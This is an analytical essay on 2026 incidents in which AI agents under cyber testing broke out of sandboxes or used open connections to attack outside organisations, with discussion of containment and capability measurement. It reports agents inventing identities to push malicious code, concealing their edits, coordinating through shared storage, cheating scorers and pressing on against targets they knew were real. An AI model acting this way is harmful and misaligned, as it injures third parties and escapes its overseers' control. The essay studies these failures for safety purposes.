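On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. An executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the title doesn't refer specifically to AI far beyond human ability.

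The document sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system causes a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

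The most important recommendation for test design is to build controls on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This rule is conservative by design, because testers don't wait for evidence that a particular model can do so. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, sending any network traffic through a monitored gateway to approved addresses, and discarding each computer after one run. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that testers should plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, and have a policy for shutting down if the monitors fail. Before restarting, they should check that every layer of containment works.

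The practices don't remove the need to estimate capability. Senior leaders are supposed to start or resume a test only if they are satisfied with the level of risk, and they can't judge that without some idea of what the model might do.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the document because its practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. About half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the document does leave a gap, because outsiders don't choose the containment and can't inspect it.

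In November NIST set out plans to revise its general guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk also reports plans for a group of organisations to discuss monitoring and containing agents. The October practices remain voluntary guidance.

### Can a sandbox be enough?

People disagree about what the failures of 2026 imply for containment. One view is that the sandboxes failed mostly because people set them up badly. Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside testing company. Irregular traced the cases disclosed by its customers to a single issue in one test scenario, and fixed it. If most failures have causes like these, testers need better checklists rather than a new theory of containment.

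SC Media accepts that account for those cases but warns against treating all the failures alike, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which no checklist could have included. Schneier (2026) is more pessimistic in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoting a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer commonly used as a sandbox, can't contain a modern agent with strong cyber skills.

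Green, who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, gives some support to both sides. He faults OpenAI's staff for not acting on a warning sign they saw in May and for later leaving a known flaw unrepaired. Better management might have stopped the incident early. But he also raises a problem that managing each sandbox well wouldn't solve. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Green explains that agents in separately isolated sandboxes could leave each other instructions in shared storage, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behavior. He thinks email and shared documents could also carry instructions between the agents people use every day, which would create the conditions for a self-spreading attack.

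A tester who checked each of those sandboxes separately might have judged them all sound. Giving every run its own storage would close that route but make tests slower and more expensive. It would also prevent agents from cooperating, so a tester who wants to know what agents can do together has to leave some such channel open.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also notes that a sandbox controls what an agent can reach, but not what the agent is allowed to do once it gets there. In CoSAI's example, an agent was restricted to one part of a gym's booking system but could act on anyone's reservation there, so a more secure sandbox wouldn't have helped.

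The configuration view is probably right about several of the incidents, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. AISI made a setup error in Zero Energy even though a national security agency had helped review the design. People will keep making such mistakes, and a capable agent may try thousands of things in a run, so it is likely to find a mistake that matters. Whether a configuration is good enough therefore depends on the agent's capability.

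Sandboxing could still be enough for a particular test if the tester removes outside connections instead of relying on software to guard them. A practice network with no route to the internet and nothing valuable on it could probably contain a model with much stronger hacking skills than a monitored gateway could. The tester can't seal the network completely, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and the harness has to send its commands to the practice network and return the results. The tester therefore has to judge the security of at least one connection before knowing what the model can do.

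## When tests did the harm they were meant to measure: the 2026 cyber evaluations

In 2026 three organisations mishandled their tests' connection to the outside world, and the models they were testing attacked uninvolved people and companies. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but they broke out. Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular believed a test environment was sealed when it was open to the internet. Not all of these mistakes support the argument that containment depends on already knowing what a system can do.

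### An open connection at AISI

In late July, AISI was comparing a new practice network with an existing one. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its own systems. It gave them internet access to download tools, which was then its standard practice in cyber testing, and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

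AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. In terms of the condition *c* ≤ *k* (capability no greater than containment), AISI had set *k* at a level that seemed adequate for the earlier models and kept it there as *c* rose.

No barrier separated the agents from the public, either. AISI relied on the agents to use the internet only to fetch tools. It hadn't told them to leave strangers alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained by their developers to behave as intended needed such instructions.

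Some evidence against this assumption was already available. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Anthropic responded by searching its own records, and on 23 July it stopped all its cyber evaluations. AISI's test was still running with an open connection on 28 July. The AISI and OpenAI announcements were both evidence from outside the test that agents were going further than their testers intended, although a model that cheats on a task won't necessarily deceive a stranger, and AISI's agents, unlike OpenAI's, didn't need to escape from a sandbox.

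Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent, which, according to AISI, made a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused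 accounts and materials it had left behind.

The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The first unsanctioned action had gone unnoticed for about three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

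A misconfigured prompt may have encouraged the agents. In a number of runs, it led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI concluded that testers should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its assigned task, and should limit in advance how far it can get. It now requires a positive justification for internet access, one of several changes to its test environments.

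### What the October studies added

AISI and Anthropic both published further studies of the incident on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

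AISI also edited the summary the model was given of its work so far, to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often after this change. Better information about who was real might therefore not have prevented the incident, which is a reason to prefer containment that works whatever the model believes.

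Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% isn't directly comparable with the 21% of original runs (9 of 43) in which Mythos 5 did anything unsanctioned, because each replay started partway through a run that went wrong rather than at the beginning.

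Both organisations had a stake in the findings, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model. In August AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident as well, and that they were still working out the scope.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find security flaws and write working attacks on them. OpenAI ran it in July on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI switched off the usual filters and gave some agents far more computing time than its products allow.

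Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them get it through an internal package service. It expected this setup to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

That understanding should have changed before July. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for each other in the package service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

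Agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and restricted what agents could request. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began reaching the internet again by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw.

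The decision to resume is probably the clearest example of the circle in the three cases. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that its agents could take over the package service, which gave it a new lower bound on *c*. It fixed the weaknesses the agents had found, which raised *k* roughly to the level they had shown. To resume safely, it needed an upper bound on what else they could find, and the break-in didn't provide one.

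A breakdown in communication made this worse. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' messages to each other were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Someone who had compared the May, June and July reports might have kept the tests closed even without a precise estimate of *c*.

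### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, study what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems, and OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories.

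The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that seemed impossible, so they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that finding this information was a stronger motive than stealing the answers. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group.

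OpenAI's figures suggest how much the impossible tasks mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A little arithmetic gives

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before either company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out during a test. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe. It received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected the two incidents on 20 July.

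OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger controls given what the models had shown they could do, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully reliable. It also attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The incident seems more foreseeable than that description suggests, since agents had reached the internet in May and taken control of the package service in June.

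The outside investigation was valuable but narrow. The three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not investigate the earlier warnings, so the account of what OpenAI knew in May and June rests on OpenAI's own report.

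### The sealed environment that wasn't

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular.

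The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, run without the safeguards used on released models. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open without either of them knowing.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually identified the company as real but continued the attack.

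Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic found all three cases within two days of starting its search, although the earliest dated from April. It reached two of the victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated and had treated this as true, arguably with good reason.

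In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Since April it had put a great deal of work into its own security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

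In September Anthropic (2026) also withdrew some of its claims about what Claude had believed. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with added evidence that the environment was real. This made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly, in addition to the test being badly configured.

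By then Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed this incident because it left out some runs that turned out to have internet access, so Anthropic had in effect again misjudged which environments were connected. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It has given METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

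Other developers had similar trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's summer reporting on breaches at three labs that shared one vendor. It also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. The Indian Express lists Google among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents.

### Which of these failures was about capability?

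One way to compare the cases is to ask whether a much weaker model would have done the same damage in the same environment. At OpenAI it almost certainly wouldn't have. The agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws in a barrier that OpenAI had deliberately put there, which is what it means for *c* to exceed *k*.

In Irregular's environment, *k* was close to zero because the connection was already open. Anthropic says Claude got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The most important fix was to check that the connection was closed, which doesn't require estimating a model's capability. Capability still affected how bad the result was. Mythos 5 got past a series of obstacles to publish its package, and a less persistent model might have given up.

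AISI's case is harder to classify. AISI had chosen not to put a barrier between the agents and the internet, so no barrier failed. It had judged that the agents would use the internet harmlessly, which was apparently true of earlier models but then stopped being true. The change was partly in capability, since an agent needs considerable skill to invent several people and use them in a long argument with a software maintainer. It was also partly in propensity, since an equally skilled model that stayed within its instructions would have been safe with the same connection.

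So the circular argument explains OpenAI's incident well, AISI's in part, and Irregular's hardly at all. The incidents are not all evidence that models can now break out of their sandboxes, because in at least one case the sandbox was already open.

Another cause common to all the cases is that at least some agents couldn't complete their task as intended, or believed they couldn't. AISI's prompts were sometimes wrong, many ExploitGym tasks may have no solution, and some of Irregular's fictional targets were unreachable. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it.

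This is good advice, but it's difficult to follow for the hardest tasks. Testers know a解 task can be solved if they planted the flaw in a practice network themselves, but not if they're testing whether a model can break real software that nobody has broken before. OpenAI can't be sure that all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, because some may only be too hard for any model so far. Removing them would make the test safer, but they're the tasks that could show whether a new model is better than every earlier one.

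### One run in 12, or one in 23,500

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Both figures come from cyber tests with safeguards off, but AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's.

To see what a rare event means for a tester, let *p* be the probability that any one run goes wrong, and suppose that runs are independent. The probability of seeing at least one bad run in *n* runs is

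1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1/23,500 and *n* = 122, this comes to about 0.5%. So if AISI's true rate had been as low as Anthropic's, a test of AISI's size would have missed the problem 99.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

or about 70,000 runs. At a rate of 8.2%, about 35 runs are enough.

Anthropic reports that the affected runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. At that length, 70,000 runs would take between 80 and 270 years of agent time. A developer can run many agents at once, but it would still have to pay for all of that time and contain every agent throughout.

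By the same formula, a tester who sees no bad runs in *n* attempts can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The five models that did nothing wrong at AISI had 44 runs between them, so even if all five shared the same rate, it could be nearly 7%, higher than the 3% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. They may be better behaved than Mythos 5, but 44 runs are too few to show that they are better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

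Neither one in 12 nor one in 23,500 is a general rate at which models misbehave, partly because the two organisations counted different things. AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into somebody's systems. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's figure would be much lower.

The set-ups also differed. Every AISI run had an open connection, and a number of them had a misleading prompt. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were ones in which the model *could* have obtained internet access, and presumably few of them combined a working connection with an unreachable target. Let *s* be the share of runs with such a dangerous set-up and *q* the probability that a model does harm in one. The overall rate is then

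*p* = *sq*.

In a simulated version of its incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. If *q* were 0.8 for all the models, an overall rate of one in 23,500 would mean that about one run in 19,000 had the dangerous set-up. The low overall rate would then mostly measure how rarely testers made this mistake, and would give very little information about how the models behave when testers do make it. A tester would learn more from a few dozen runs with the dangerous set-up than from 70,000 ordinary ones.

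The other weak point is the assumption that runs are independent. At AISI, later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the ten runs weren't ten separate decisions to misbehave. The problem was much worse at OpenAI, where Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. When agents can reach each other, one unusual run may draw in hundreds of others, and a calculation that treats every run separately will badly underestimate the chance of a large incident.

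### Did the tests work?

All this could count as a success, because testers exist to find out what models do before the public has to, and they found something important. AISI describes its incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. The models were also running without protections that customers' versions have. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure outside a task's scope more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

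The incidents also showed OpenAI that its agents could get into parts of Hugging Face, a real company with real security. A test on a practice network could not have provided that evidence.

The three tests measured what the models could do when told to attack something. None was designed to find out whether a model would attack outsiders, and the testers learned of the attacks from a general security alert, a victim's announcement and a search of old records. Anthropic did have audits intended to catch bad behaviour before release, but it acknowledges that they gave no warning of misalignment this severe. OpenAI's test didn't measure capability properly either, because many of the agents were trying to fool the scorer.

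"Before release" is also only partly true of these tests. According to Kumari, approved organisations in the United States already had access to Mythos 5 by the end of June, several weeks before AISI's test. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The January run with Opus 4.6 took place before release, but Anthropic discovered what had happened only in August, when customers had been using the finished model for months, so the discovery came too late to inform the decision to release it.

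A better defence of the tests is that researchers learned from them what to look for. AISI and Anthropic have since reproduced much of the behaviour in simulations, without putting outsiders at risk. In principle they could have done this earlier, but Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and it got the idea only from a real incident. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one we get.

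That is a reason to learn as much as possible from the incidents, and the companies' pauses in training suggest that they took the incidents seriously. But it isn't a reason to count them as tests that worked. Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's cases hadn't agreed to take part, and AISI's incident ended without known harm partly because a volunteer maintainer was careful. All three environments failed the stricter standard that AISI (2026) itself set in October, which was that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

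## Giving a score meaning from outside the test

A test that stays inside its sandbox still gives the developer only a raw score. Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, but it would have scored higher if AISI had chosen easier ones. To learn what a score implies about danger, testers need to compare it with something outside the test. They can ask how long the tasks take a skilled person, or whether people with the model achieve more than people without it. They can also change the software around the model and see how much the score changes.

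### Timing people on the same tasks

The best-known yardstick is human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed experts on software tasks, then estimated the task length at which each model has a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes of expert work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a slow worker affects the result less than in an ordinary average. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

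*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *P* is the model's probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1.

METR's method is close to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend, since it measures a feature of the task independently of the model and plots success against it. But the time a task takes a person doesn't always match how hard it is for a machine. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only one to three minutes on these tasks.

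The human times also depend on who does the work. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire could finish in two hours, but someone who already knows the project might be much faster. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased towards METR's peers. This matters less for comparing models, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the models would stay in the same order. It matters more if a developer reads a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a real hacker's work.

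In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects instead that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. He's right if the user is a company that wants to hand work over to a model, but an attacker may need to succeed only once and can often try again. How much retrying helps depends on the task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would mainly help with the tasks that had mixed results.

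### Why long horizons are unreliable

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

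The method needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR brackets a model's ability between easy tasks it can do and hard ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

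Shorter horizons can rest on few tasks too. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained its model on similar ones without meaning to cheat.

When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR also found that, for recent models, fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. So a developer who builds a sandbox for the published 80% horizon could be preparing for half the model's true horizon.

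METR has since added much longer tasks, so the 16-hour limit applies to the earlier set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks depend on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

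Human baselines also become more expensive to measure as tasks get longer. A single attempt at a 200-hour task would occupy a skilled professional for five working weeks, and the attempt might fail.

### Eleven hours or 270

In June, METR (2026) published three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

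| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. It is also nine times the length of METR's longest task, so it depends almost entirely on extending the curve beyond the data. Discarding the runs that involved cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

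A model that steals the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work, so counting the theft as success overstates its programming skill. Counting it as failure, which is the usual rule, treats the model as unable to do a task that it may never have seriously attempted. For a tester worried about hacking, a worse problem with the usual rule is that it counts getting at hidden source code as a failure, even though that is part of what a hacker does. It would make more sense to score the cheating separately, as evidence about a different ability.

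METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It therefore didn't think the model could fully automate AI research. This method seems reasonable for a model that resembles its predecessors, but it would work badly for one that breaks the trend, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's cyber tasks.

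The benchmark scores also came from OpenAI, so they weren't fully independent evidence. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

### Trials with novices

To assess whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, testers can give some beginners the model and others only the internet, then compare what the two groups manage to do. Hours of software work are the wrong unit for measuring this risk.

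A post on Planned Obsolescence proposes a demanding version in which each participant would get $50,000, a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. They would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the practical skills themselves. The virus could be a defective one that causes mild, treatable symptoms at worst, and an expert could watch and step in if needed.

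In a more modest trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet on harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for dangerous work. Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the two nearly equal. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold increase but very weak evidence against a doubling. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly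 four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results came out. For a model released in 2026, the results are evidence about a predecessor. Researchers can't do much about this delay, since they have to recruit people, give them time in a laboratory and analyse the results.

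Even if the result were clear, the trial would still differ from a real attack. A participant in an approved laboratory doesn't have to obtain a dangerous organism or hide from the police, but a real attacker might have more time, money or determination than a volunteer. The trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate what an attacker could do.

### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, created by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing context, meaning the information a model has available as it works.

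Both scores came out on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. Each score measures a model together with its equipment. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare the model with others, which makes sense because a comparison should keep the equipment the same. The higher figure matters more for judging danger, and even 99.9% isn't an upper limit on the model's ability.

Not every change of harness matters this much. When METR moved its tests to new software in January, it ran three models on its new tasks under both systems and found very similar horizons (116 and 119 minutes for o3). But on the older tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under the old system. A change of harness that makes no difference for one model or set of tasks may still make a difference for another.

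### Does capability have a scale?

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural scale, so differences and ratios between scores mislead. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Nobody has shown that equal differences in AI benchmark scores are equal differences in capability. Astra scored 1.6 times as high with the second harness as with the first, while its failure rate fell by a factor of 373, from 37.3% to 0.1%. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures how much more capable the second harness made it.

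Time horizons don't avoid this problem, even though four hours is twice as long as two. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and Opus 4.6 at about 720. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 400-minute gain between those two releases was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If we count doublings instead, Opus 4.6 was 1.2 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which was about 6.5 doublings ahead of GPT-4. The second description sounds more plausible, but we can't tell from the measurements which one to use.

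METR has also tried measuring capability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human get the same improvement for the same cost. METR tested this on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure shows how economically a model does one particular job, so it doesn't give a general scale of capability either, even though a dollar is the same unit for every task.

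The objection matters more for safety margins than for the safety condition *c* ≤ *k*, which depends only on order and so is unaffected by stretching the scale. A margin, as in *k* = *u* + *m*, depends on the size of the units. If a developer builds a sandbox for twice the time horizon of the last model, nobody knows how much additional hacking skill that covers.

Testers can ask yes-or-no questions about defined tasks without relying on any scale of capability. One such question is whether Mythos Preview, with a given harness and 100 million tokens, can take over AISI's 32-step practice network at least once in ten attempts. It did so three times. A developer can also ask whether a model can escape from a particular sandbox, and the answer is more useful than a general score for designing the next sandbox.

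This reply seems right to me, but it is limited because the answer to a specific question covers only that question. A developer would need many such answers to cover the ways a model could do harm, and success on one network doesn't show what the model would do on another. The tester also has to say in advance what counts as success, including whether cheating does.

### When models fail, and when they pass

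When a model fails a test, the result can reassure people more than it should. Planned Obsolescence describes a test by the research organisation Future House, in which models did much worse than PhD-level researchers at working out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. But the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't, so models with web search might have done a lot better. A low score may also be due to a filter, a scoring rule or the model underperforming on purpose.

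Outside testers often have too little time and access to rule these explanations out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the testing organisation Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR says a time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. Charnock and colleagues expect that more time and deeper access would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because testers could repeat and debug their tests.

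As with Righetti's easy tests, passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. AISI found that leading models answered difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look things up, but answering questions isn't laboratory work. If a model then learned to troubleshoot experiments, a sceptic could object that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask it. Planned Obsolescence warns that testers will keep responding to such objections with harder tests, until a model is dangerous and no existing test can convince anyone that it is. It suggests agreeing beforehand on a test hard enough that passing it would justify costly action, but acknowledges that people might disagree about whether 5% or 50% of novices would need to succeed.

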